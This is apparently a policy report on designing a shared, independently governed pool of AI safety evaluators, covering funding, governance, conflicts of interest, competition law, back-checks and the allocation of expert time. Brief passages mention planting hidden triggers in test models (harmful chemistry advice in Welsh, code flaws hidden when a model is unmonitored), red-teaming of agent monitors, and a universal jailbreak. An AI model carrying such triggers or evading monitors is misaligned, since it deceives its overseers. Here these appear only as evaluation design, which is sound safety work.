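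The cases don't prove that the principles caused the success. Villagers who trust each other may both write better rules and take better care of a forest. A forest's condition can also affect how villagers manage it. One study in India linked guards to forests in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom's research group was based, though they tried to limit bias by following each study's conclusions over their own impressions. They found the principles well supported but incomplete. They were unsure whether the principles apply to larger systems, and none of this evidence comes from technology companies.

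### Where the comparison with villages fails

Expulsion is a serious threat mainly to small members, because a large developer can leave the pool and hire its own virologists. A family in Törbel, by contrast, needed the pasture to live. Cox and colleagues cite research suggesting that communities manage a resource better when they depend on it, and that access to outside markets can weaken cooperation.

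Developers also compete with one another, and one may win customers if a rival's release slips by a month. A member could book evaluators it doesn't need, or file complaints, to slow a rival's tests. The charter should treat repeated unused bookings as an offence even if the member pays for them.

The most important difference is who suffers when things go wrong. Villagers who overgrazed a meadow hurt themselves and their neighbours, but if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no connection to the pool. All five members in the voting example, who together pay 100% of the fees, could agree to halve the length of every biology test, and the public would be less safe.

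Outsiders therefore need votes on some subjects. The charter could require two of three independent directors to approve any change to minimum testing, publication or penalties. A public-health body, a consumer group and a government institute could each appoint one director for a fixed term, and members shouldn't be able to dismiss them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar protection. Separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest public forums and deliberative polling, which surveys people after they have learned about and discussed a subject. The directors could use these to learn what the public wants, but neither method can block a bad rule.

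Kalkar and colleagues would go further and give companies no role in governing the body that collects the money and assigns the evaluators. This conflicts with Ostrom's third principle, but the two can apply to different decisions. Members know when they need evaluators, so they can write sensible booking rules. They have a conflict of interest in deciding how thorough the evaluations should be, so a separate administrator should handle assignments and payment.

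### What competition law allows

Members of a pool are competitors, so they can break competition law at their meetings even if they mean well. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, regardless of any benefits. They judge most other cooperation by its overall effect on competition. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser coordination that restrict competition. It exempts cooperation that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains.

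Sharing a safety finding usually doesn't reduce competition. If the pool warns its members that a certain kind of prompt gets models to explain how to build a bomb, each can fix its own model and still compete on price, quality and speed. Similarly, the US competition agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

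An agreement that nobody will release a model before March is much riskier, because customers lose the chance to buy a better product sooner. A safety motive may not make it legal. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous work, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The lawsuit against four AI developers over an alleged slowdown could raise the same issue.

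A minimum testing period falls in between, because it protects the quality of the tests but may also delay releases. Members will be safer if each remains free to choose its own release date and starts testing earlier, or if a law sets the minimum so that rivals don't have to agree on one.

Members could use the booking calendar to guess when a rival plans a launch, so only the administrator should see all of it. For example, booking three biologists for the first half of May would suggest a launch soon afterwards. A member whose evaluator is late should be told that the previous assignment has overrun, but not whose it was. This secrecy makes it harder for members to monitor each other as Ostrom's farmers did, which is another reason to have a compliance officer.

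Pay needs similar care. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' plan for assigning evaluators would require fixed prices. They note that American antitrust law applies to nonprofits too, but wonder whether an exception might be possible. Members also shouldn't agree with each other on what to pay their testers, or promise not to hire each other's testers.

The charter should require the precautions trade associations commonly take, including written agendas, minutes and a competition lawyer at meetings. It should ban discussion of prices, customers or release plans. Admission criteria should be objective, because a pool that employs most of the good evaluators could harm a competitor by shutting it out. American founders can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan.

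### What the new laws require

Several American states passed laws on independent evaluation in 2026. The table gives the position in October, as Kalkar and colleagues report it.

| Measure | Status | Developers | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No duty to obtain an evaluation | State designation, due by 2028, for those that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
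| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No duty to obtain an audit reported | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted | The largest frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | Would need a licence through the Department of Commerce |

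Under the Illinois law, an evaluator that gets most of its income from pool members' fees may not count as financially independent of them, even if an administrator passes on the money. Founders should ask the state about this before they promise members that the pool's reports will satisfy the law.

Compulsory audits would also take up a lot of evaluators' time. Suppose each audit requires three people for the 20 business days that AEF-1 treats as a common minimum, or 12 expert-weeks. Five large members would then need 60 expert-weeks a year for the Illinois audits. If the FRONTIER AI Act passed, they would need two assessments a year each, or 120 expert-weeks in total, even if the same work satisfied both laws. An administrator may be able to spread the audits over the year, since they needn't coincide with launches.

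Other measures could change how much legal protection members and evaluators get. A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 creates a pilot scheme with up to five approved evaluators. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A federal discussion draft from June would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws.

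When an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, it is still mostly unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Fathom warns that this uncertainty discourages people from entering the field and makes evaluators hard to insure. A pool's charter can specify who buys the evaluators' insurance and who pays their legal costs if someone sues. These terms should also cover lawsuits by members, since a developer that dislikes a report could otherwise threaten a small evaluator with legal bills it can't afford.

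## Choosing, paying and checking the evaluators

An evaluator that a developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, since it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Credit rating agencies were in this position before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks paid the agencies to rate securities, and that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

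*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy for this kind of conflict of interest in an experiment with Indian factories.

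### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in one study hired private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

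Even so, plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently making up readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half of the plants to use it in 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

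1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

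The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some of those auditors' readings so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Audit reports under the old system were mostly false. For example, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

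| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

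About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the measurable improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

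Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which ones worked. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, but only in the new system. This suggests that the pay helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient one, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

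Checks work better when developers don't choose their evaluators. Suppose a developer does choose, and an evaluator can keep a $1 million contract by leaving a serious flaw out of its report. If the pool repeats one evaluation in five, and a repeat has a 70% chance of exposing the omission, the evaluator has a 14% chance of getting caught. A penalty would have to exceed about $7 million to deter it, which few small evaluators could pay. If an administrator assigns the work instead, the evaluator gains nothing by leaving out the flaw, and a small penalty may be enough.

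Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on their workload and compulsory rotation before the experiment, and its audits were still unreliable. The designers of an AI pool shouldn't expect similar rules to work if developers still choose and pay their evaluators. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, and measuring pollution is much easier than measuring whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat's regulator could also act on a bad report, and in the year before the experiment about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off. More honest reports on AI models may change little if nobody can make developers respond to them.

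### A fund that assigns and pays

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI that resembles Gujarat's in some ways. One body would certify evaluators and review the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed within that body but governed separately, would collect developers' fees and assign and pay the evaluators. The administrator would not see their findings, because it only needs to know whether they have done the work.

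Evaluators would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan that specifies the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and stand aside if they have a conflict of interest, would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices. This order guards against the problem seen in Gujarat, where an auditor who didn't measure anything could easily offer the lowest price. If several evaluators qualify, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object if it had evidence of a conflict or a missing skill, but couldn't choose a replacement.

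The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Ordinary evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeat evaluations, retests and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests and methods that others can reuse |
| Public reporting | Reports on the combined findings |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals |

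Neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block spending from the reserve. This protection is worth copying even in a small pool, because back-checks are the easiest work to postpone when several developers want tests at once, and whoever votes on the budget will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere.

Evaluators would receive part of their pay when they finish collecting data, part when they deliver evidence that someone else can inspect, and the rest when they submit the final report. They would get nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A bonus for each failure would encourage them to report one flaw as several.

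With staged payment, if a developer delays access, the evaluator can't finish collecting data and doesn't get paid. This puts pressure on a small organisation to accept whatever the developer offers, so the pool should pay in full for a documented attempt that failed because the developer withheld access.

Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring developers to contribute. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their products, and listed companies must pay for the body that oversees their auditors. A voluntary pool can hold developers to their payments only by contract. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board over six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. But Meta decides whether to provide more when that money runs out. A pool can get similar temporary protection by collecting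 a year's fees in advance and refusing refunds.

The proposal would also be expensive to copy in full. Besides the administrator and the committee, it calls for an arbitrator, panels to review disputed findings and bodies to validate methods. Three developers that need 84 expert-weeks of testing a year could spend more on all of these than on the tests. They could start with a part-time administrator and a committee of three independent people, and add the rest if the pool grows. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for an evaluation start-up, which could gain if developers had to pay for independent tests.

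### Three other sources of money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes a simpler proposal, an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each large developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum could help launch it.

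A levy on capital spending grows as developers build more, but it would undercharge a developer that rents its computers. It also makes each extra test free to the developer, so members may ask for more than the pool can supply. Kalkar and colleagues would base fees mainly on the expected work, which discourages waste but also gives developers a reason to ask for less testing. A pool could limit both excessive requests and undertesting by charging every member in advance for a required minimum of testing and charging separately for anything extra.

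Philanthropy currently pays for much of the independent testing. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. These donations let METR test models without charging developers, though it still depends on developers for access. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

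Anthropic pays Accenture directly but seems to regard this arrangement as temporary. It said publicly that the work was too important and urgent to wait, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What could still compromise the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | The evaluator can lose its fee and its access |
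| Philanthropy | Donors | The developer, if the evaluator agrees | The evaluator can lose its access, and donors can change their priorities |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | Developers can stop contributing |
| Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Developers, under a law | An allocation committee | The committee can make poor choices or have favourites |

A voluntary pool would fit most easily in the third row. Donors could help by paying for back-checks, which members have the least reason to fund generously.

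### When developers should choose

There is a reasonable case for letting a developer choose its own evaluator, because it knows which skills its staff lack and which parts of a new model are unusual. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) emphasises that outside assessments should be secure and suited to their purpose. A developer may know, for example, that one of three available biologists has already used its testing software, and choosing that person could save a week.

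Developers' trust in evaluators also matters, because evaluators may see a model months before competitors do. A developer will probably show more to people it has worked with than to strangers sent by a committee. A hostile developer can withhold useful information by answering only the exact questions evaluators ask.

Choosing evaluators without bids is also faster. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to figures cited by Kalkar and colleagues. If the committee spent three weeks collecting and comparing bids, about a third of the time between releases would pass before testing began.

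A pool's administrator can cut the time an assignment takes to a day or two by checking evaluators' security and agreeing standard contracts in advance, and by keeping a list of who is free. The administrator can also use the developer's knowledge by asking it to describe the skills it needs without naming particular evaluators.

Developers should have to give a specific reason for rejecting an evaluator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. If each developer could reject one evaluator without giving a reason, they might all reject the one known for severe reports, and the others would learn to be gentler. The compliance officer should also investigate whenever members suddenly stop accepting an evaluator after a critical report.

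Who chooses the evaluators should depend on the purpose of the work. A developer can choose and pay its own evaluators when it wants extra staff or expertise, but the pool's administrator should choose them for independent checks. An evaluator that has recently provided a developer with extra staff or expertise shouldn't carry out independent checks on that developer.

### Admission standards

Customers find it hard to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that people in the field can have impressive online profiles without having done this kind of work. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. A pool that did the same would overload those evaluators and never find out whether others were as good.

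The pool should admit evaluators for particular kinds of work, since someone who can test a model's hacking skills may know nothing about virology. Kalkar and colleagues recommend checking technical skill, subject knowledge and quality control. They would require less paperwork from small organisations, for which detailed protocols and declarations of interest may be enough. If an assignment needs skills that no single evaluator has, several can work together as long as one remains responsible for the report.

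Conflicts of interest need firmer rules. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) provides a starting point. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This rule will exclude some of the most experienced people from some assignments, because many good evaluators used to work for AI developers and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, former employees often can't sell their shares for some time.

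A shared pool should go further than this. Suppose an evaluator owns shares in one member and is assigned to test its closest rival. Her shares might rise if the rival had to delay its release, so she could benefit from writing a harsh report. She should not evaluate either company. If that leaves nobody qualified, the administrator can let her do the technical work while someone without shares writes the conclusions.

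An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to embarrass it now. The charter could bar evaluators from taking a job with a developer for a year after assessing it, but the pool would then have to pay them enough to accept this restriction.

Evaluators also shouldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they find. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. American law now bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI by having evaluators describe a flaw and the evidence needed to show that the developer had fixed it, but leave the repair to others.

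This is a problem for weak developers, which may need an expert's help to fix a flaw. The pool can send one evaluator to help and another, from a different organisation, to test the result. This will be slower for small members, but it prevents evaluators from testing fixes they helped make.

Since AEF-1 relies on disclosure, a pool should write its conditions into contracts and refuse to assign anyone who doesn't meet them.

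### Planted flaws

Certificates and declarations don't show whether an evaluator can find problems. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct results the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar tests for AI evaluators, preferably hidden among ordinary assignments so that evaluators don't make a special effort.

A pool could take a model whose files anyone can download and train ten flaws into it. The model might give dangerous chemistry advice when the user writes in Welsh, or hide mistakes in code when told that nobody will check it. The administrator then gives the model to an evaluator as if it were a normal assignment. This will work better for evaluators who work remotely than for embedded ones, who would notice that no developer was involved.

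Suppose the evaluator finds six of the ten planted flaws and another nine that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, she has found about 60% of the unplanted flaws too, so the model has about 15 of them (9 ÷ 0.6) and about six are still undiscovered. This estimate is very rough because, with only ten planted flaws, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of unplanted flaws between about 10 and 34. Planted flaws may also be easier to find if the people who design them think like the people who look for them.

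The test should also count false alarms, because an evaluator could find all ten flaws by reporting every odd answer, and a developer would waste weeks investigating. Afterwards, the organisers should destroy the altered model, or at least make sure nobody releases it by mistake.

### Repeating part of an evaluation

Back-checks test whether an evaluator's actual reports are accurate. They are possible only if the original evaluator keeps good records. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for others to repeat an evaluation or its methods where feasible. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on tests that software grades. It recommends that evaluators record how they worded their questions,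 which settings they used and what they changed along the way, and that they compare a representative sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

The developer must also keep a copy of the exact model that the evaluator tested, because a back-check on a newer version could produce a different result even if the first evaluator did everything right.

Models can also give different answers to the same question, so small differences between two tests may be due to chance. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 200 attempts, and the back-check finds 20 of 200. Even if both evaluators worked perfectly, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. If the back-check found 30 of 200, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the administrator should ask what went wrong. A pattern of small errors in the developer's favour would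 also deserve attention. The Gujarat researchers looked for such patterns by averaging each auditor's errors over several pollutants.

Red-teaming is harder to repeat, and the International Network leaves it out of its guide. A back-checker can quickly confirm the reported flaws by replaying the attacks that succeeded. Finding flaws the original evaluator missed takes longer, because the back-checker has to try new attacks. A pool that only replays attacks will catch evaluators who invent flaws but not those who overlook them, and developers are more likely to reward evaluators for overlooking flaws.

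Back-checks needn't take much time. If the pool randomly selects 20% of its assignments and repeats a quarter of the work in each, it redoes 5% of its testing overall. That adds about four expert-weeks to the 84 that the three developers need. An evaluator with five assignments a year would have a 67% chance of at least one back-check. Since a small pool's sample could miss the most important assignments, the administrator should add any that carry unusually high stakes or prompt a credible complaint, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

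In a small pool, a back-checker from the evaluator's own team may be too lenient, and a competitor may be too critical. A university group or government institute that takes no other work from the pool would be a better choice. Gujarat used engineering colleges that could not compete for work at the same plants.

A second evaluator who uses the same method will repeat its mistakes. This mattered little in Gujarat, where the colleges and the auditors used the same established procedures to measure pollution. But if a biology quiz doesn't measure the ability to make a virus, two evaluators can get identical scores from it and both be wrong. Some back-checks should therefore use a different method to answer the original question, such as watching people attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help.

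### When one mistake reaches every member

An evaluator used by several developers can repeat a mistake across them before anyone notices, as the testing firm Irregular did with its misconfigured tests for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared pool would make this more likely if it sent most of its work to one organisation.

Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance a year of a serious fault in their evaluations. If they use separate evaluators whose faults are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If they share an evaluator and any fault reaches all of them, the chance is 5%.

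| Developers affected in a year | Separate evaluators | One common evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 95% |
| One | 13.5% | 0% |
| Two | 0.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 5% |

The average number of developers affected is the same in both columns. Sharing an evaluator makes a year without any faults more likely, but it also makes a fault at all three developers 400 times more likely. This is a bad trade if simultaneous faults do extra damage. For example, when one developer's test misses a dangerous ability, a rival's test may reveal it and prompt the first developer to look again, but this can't happen if all three tests have the same fault.

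Separate evaluators are rarely as independent as the table assumes. They may use the same free software or copy the same settings. Suppose each developer has a 5% yearly risk of a fault, of which 1 percentage point comes from something all three evaluators share and the rest is independent. The chance that all three developers suffer a fault rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times what it would be if the evaluators had nothing in common. A pool that hires three organisations but has them all use one set of tools therefore gets much less protection than it would if they worked independently.

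Some precautions take little effort. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve important steps. For example, before a test starts, a second person could confirm that it can't reach the internet. The pool can also try a new test on one member's model and examine the results for a few days before using the test on other members' models. For the most dangerous subjects, the pool should pay a second organisation to run its own tests with its own software.

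### Evaluators who think alike

A second organisation helps less if its staff think in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, which found that many evaluators and developers' employees share friends, professional contacts and ideas about what makes AI dangerous, and warned of an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators who all worry about rogue models may examine those risks closely but give little attention to how a model treats disabled users.

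Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the flaws will escape both. If they think so similarly that the second misses two-thirds of what the first missed, 20% will escape both. The pool then gets less than half the benefit it would get from a second evaluator whose mistakes were independent, for the same price.

Gujarat's accuracy bonuses could make this worse in AI. If evaluators earn more when they agree with the back-checker, they have a reason to use the method they expect the back-checker to use, and to leave out unusual findings that nobody else is likely to confirm. Until the field has more reliable methods, the pool should use back-checks to decide who gets future assignments, and investigate a disagreement before counting it against anyone.

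Recruiting more widely would help too. Fathom observes that the necessary skills are split between professional auditors, who know how to gather evidence and stay independent, and technical researchers, who know how AI systems fail. The pool could put one of each on a team. It could also use the account for new entrants to train doctors, teachers or engineers who have never worked near an AI company.

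The results of the planted-flaw tests can help an administrator choose pairs of evaluators. Suppose a test contains ten flaws. The first and second evaluators both find flaws one to six, and the third finds flaws five to nine. The third has the lowest score, but she and the first evaluator would find nine flaws together, while the first and second would find only six.

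## Dividing expert time among developers

Even a good evaluator will miss flaws if she has only a few days to look for them. The administrator therefore has to decide how many expert-weeks each member gets, and who goes first when two members want the same expert in the same week.

### Short windows and few evaluators

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and one week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can try simple prompts and existing tests, but usually lack time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders rarely get access more than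 a few weeks before a launch.

By July 2026, some testers had days to test a model where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model, so a second evaluator may add very little. Like Kokotajlo, former METR employee Lawrence Chan blames evaluators' weak bargaining position. Evaluators want more time, but the one-week figures come from Anthropic's own documents.

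Staff are scarce too. METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire researchers because of a lack of talent, not money. Its job advertisements offered up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

METR published eight tests or reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work between March and early November 2026. For one, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. For another, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities, so even three or six expert-weeks can be worthwhile. Deeper work takes much longer. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said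 that some of her colleagues had spent "the last few months" studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Six of the eight publications concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI. Anthropic may have offered more access, but a pool would need a better reason to divide its experts' time so unevenly. There is no accepted rule for dividing it that a pool could copy. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that what evaluators should prioritise was still an open question when government institutes from around the world met in San Diego in 2025.

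### Five ways to divide 40 expert-weeks

Suppose a pool has 40 expert-weeks for two members' next models. The large developer pays $3 million and the small one pays $1 million. Each model has one serious flaw, and each expert-week has a 10% chance of finding it. All *n* weeks fail with a probability of 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of finding the flaw is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If the pool divides the weeks by fee, the large developer gets 30 and has a 96% chance of learning about its flaw, while the small one gets 10 and has a 65% chance. With 20 weeks each, both have an 88% chance, and the expected number of missed flaws falls from 0.39 to 0.24. Equal shares do better because each extra week a developer gets adds less than the one before. The large developer's 30th week raises its chance by half a percentage point, while an 11th week would raise the small developer's by 3.5 points.

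Dividing expert time in proportion to fees favours rich members, which can also pay extra just before a launch to deny a rival expert time. Equal shares favour small members and those with few models to test. They also let a company get two shares by enrolling a subsidiary, and they give a member with nothing to test no reason to give up its weeks of expert time.

Allocating time first come, first served favours developers that plan far ahead or that book time in case they need it. If the large developer reserves 35 weeks in January, the small one is left with five weeks, which give it a 41% chance.

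Dividing expert time by risk sends evaluators where a missed flaw would do the most harm. But the administrator has to judge the danger before testing, largely from what the developer discloses. A developer that wants more help can exaggerate the danger, and one that wants less scrutiny can play it down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose relying mainly, for now, on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. That is harder to misrepresent than a self-assessment, but a small model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous than a large one with good safeguards. The pool's own evaluators could spend two days running the same short set of tests on every model before the administrator divides the time.

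The fifth option guarantees every member a minimum number of weeks, or floor, and divides the rest by risk. It favours small members and those with dangerous models. Members can still misstate their risk, but fewer weeks depend on it. The floor must be low enough to leave some weeks to divide by risk, since four members with a floor of ten weeks each would use up all 40.

### When one model is more dangerous

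Now suppose that the flaw would cause $100 million of damage if evaluators missed it in the large developer's model, but $500 million in the small developer's, because customers use that model to run laboratory equipment. The table shows the expected damage from missed flaws under each rule.

| Rule | Weeks (large, small) | Chance of finding the flaw (large, small) | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
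| First come, first served, if the large developer books 35 | 35, 5 | 97%, 41% | $298 million |
| By fee | 30, 10 | 96%, 65% | $179 million |
| Equal | 20, 20 | 88%, 88% | $73 million |
| By risk | 7, 33 | 52%, 97% | $63 million |
| Floor of ten, rest by risk | 13, 27 | 75%, 94% | $54 million |

Dividing all the time by risk gives the small developer too much, because the last few weeks it receives would prevent more damage at the large one. Under the best split, an extra week would prevent the same amount of damage at either developer. The floor happens to come very close to that split here. The split by fee would be best only if the large developer's model were about eight times as dangerous as the small one's.

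The large developer has good reason to object to the floor. It pays about $231,000 for each week of expert time while the small developer pays $37,000, and its chance of finding its own flaw drops from 96% to 75%. It may also feel it is paying for a rival's carelessness.

Whether the large developer should accept the floor depends on how much an accident at the small developer would hurt it. Replacing shares by fee with the floor raises the expected damage from the large developer's model by $21 million and lowers the expected damage from the small developer's model by $145 million. If the large developer bears all the damage from its own model, it gains from the change only if it also bears more than about 15% of the damage from the small developer's model.

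A compromise may keep the large developer in the pool. If the pool divides 20 weeks by fee and 20 by risk, the large developer gets 18 weeks and the small one gets 22. Their chances are 85% and 90%, and the expected damage is $64 million. That is $10 million more than with the floor, but far better than losing the member that pays three-quarters of the fees.

The 10% figure is invented, and weeks of evaluator time aren't interchangeable in practice. If a flaw shows up only in a test that takes three weeks to build, ten evaluators with one week each may never find it, while two evaluators with five weeks each might. The administrator should therefore assign time in long blocks. The charter should also guarantee everyone on the assignment enough requests to the model, or the extra evaluators will spend their time waiting.

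### Why a shared queue is shorter

Sharing can also reduce the time developers wait for a test to begin. Suppose each developer has its own team, which is busy 80% of the time. Requests arrive at random and some tests take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait, measured in test-lengths, is:

ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. At 80%, the wait is four test-lengths. If the two teams take requests from one queue, the wait becomes:

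ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

or about 1.8 test-lengths. For tests that last four weeks on average, pooling cuts the wait from 16 weeks to about seven. With a new model from each leading developer about every two months, a 16-week wait could outlast the model. The pooled pair does better because neither team sits idle while a request waits for the other.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, separate teams | Average wait, pooled pair |
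|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 test-lengths | 0.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.3 |

Leaving evaluators some spare time matters as much as pooling them. Developers wait less for two separate teams that are each busy 60% of the time than for two pooled teams that are busy 80% of the time. An administrator who tries to keep every evaluator fully booked will therefore cause very long delays.

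These figures also assume that either team can do any test. Biologists and hackers can't do each other's tests, so they need separate queues. Releases don't arrive at random either. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If two developers always want testing in the same month, their teams are busy and idle at the same times, so neither has spare time when the other needs it.

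### Bookings, reserves and priorities

The administrator can spread out demand by starting some tests earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, so evaluators shouldn't wait for release. A developer could book a long slot for an early version of a model and a short one for the final version. It needs the second slot because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can change a good deal in the 20 business days before release.

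Members could book provisional dates three months ahead and confirm them four weeks before testing starts. The administrator would offer unconfirmed weeks to the next member in the queue.

The pool also needs to reserve time for retests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A few reserved expert-days might have shown whether the fix worked, if OpenAI had also provided access in time.

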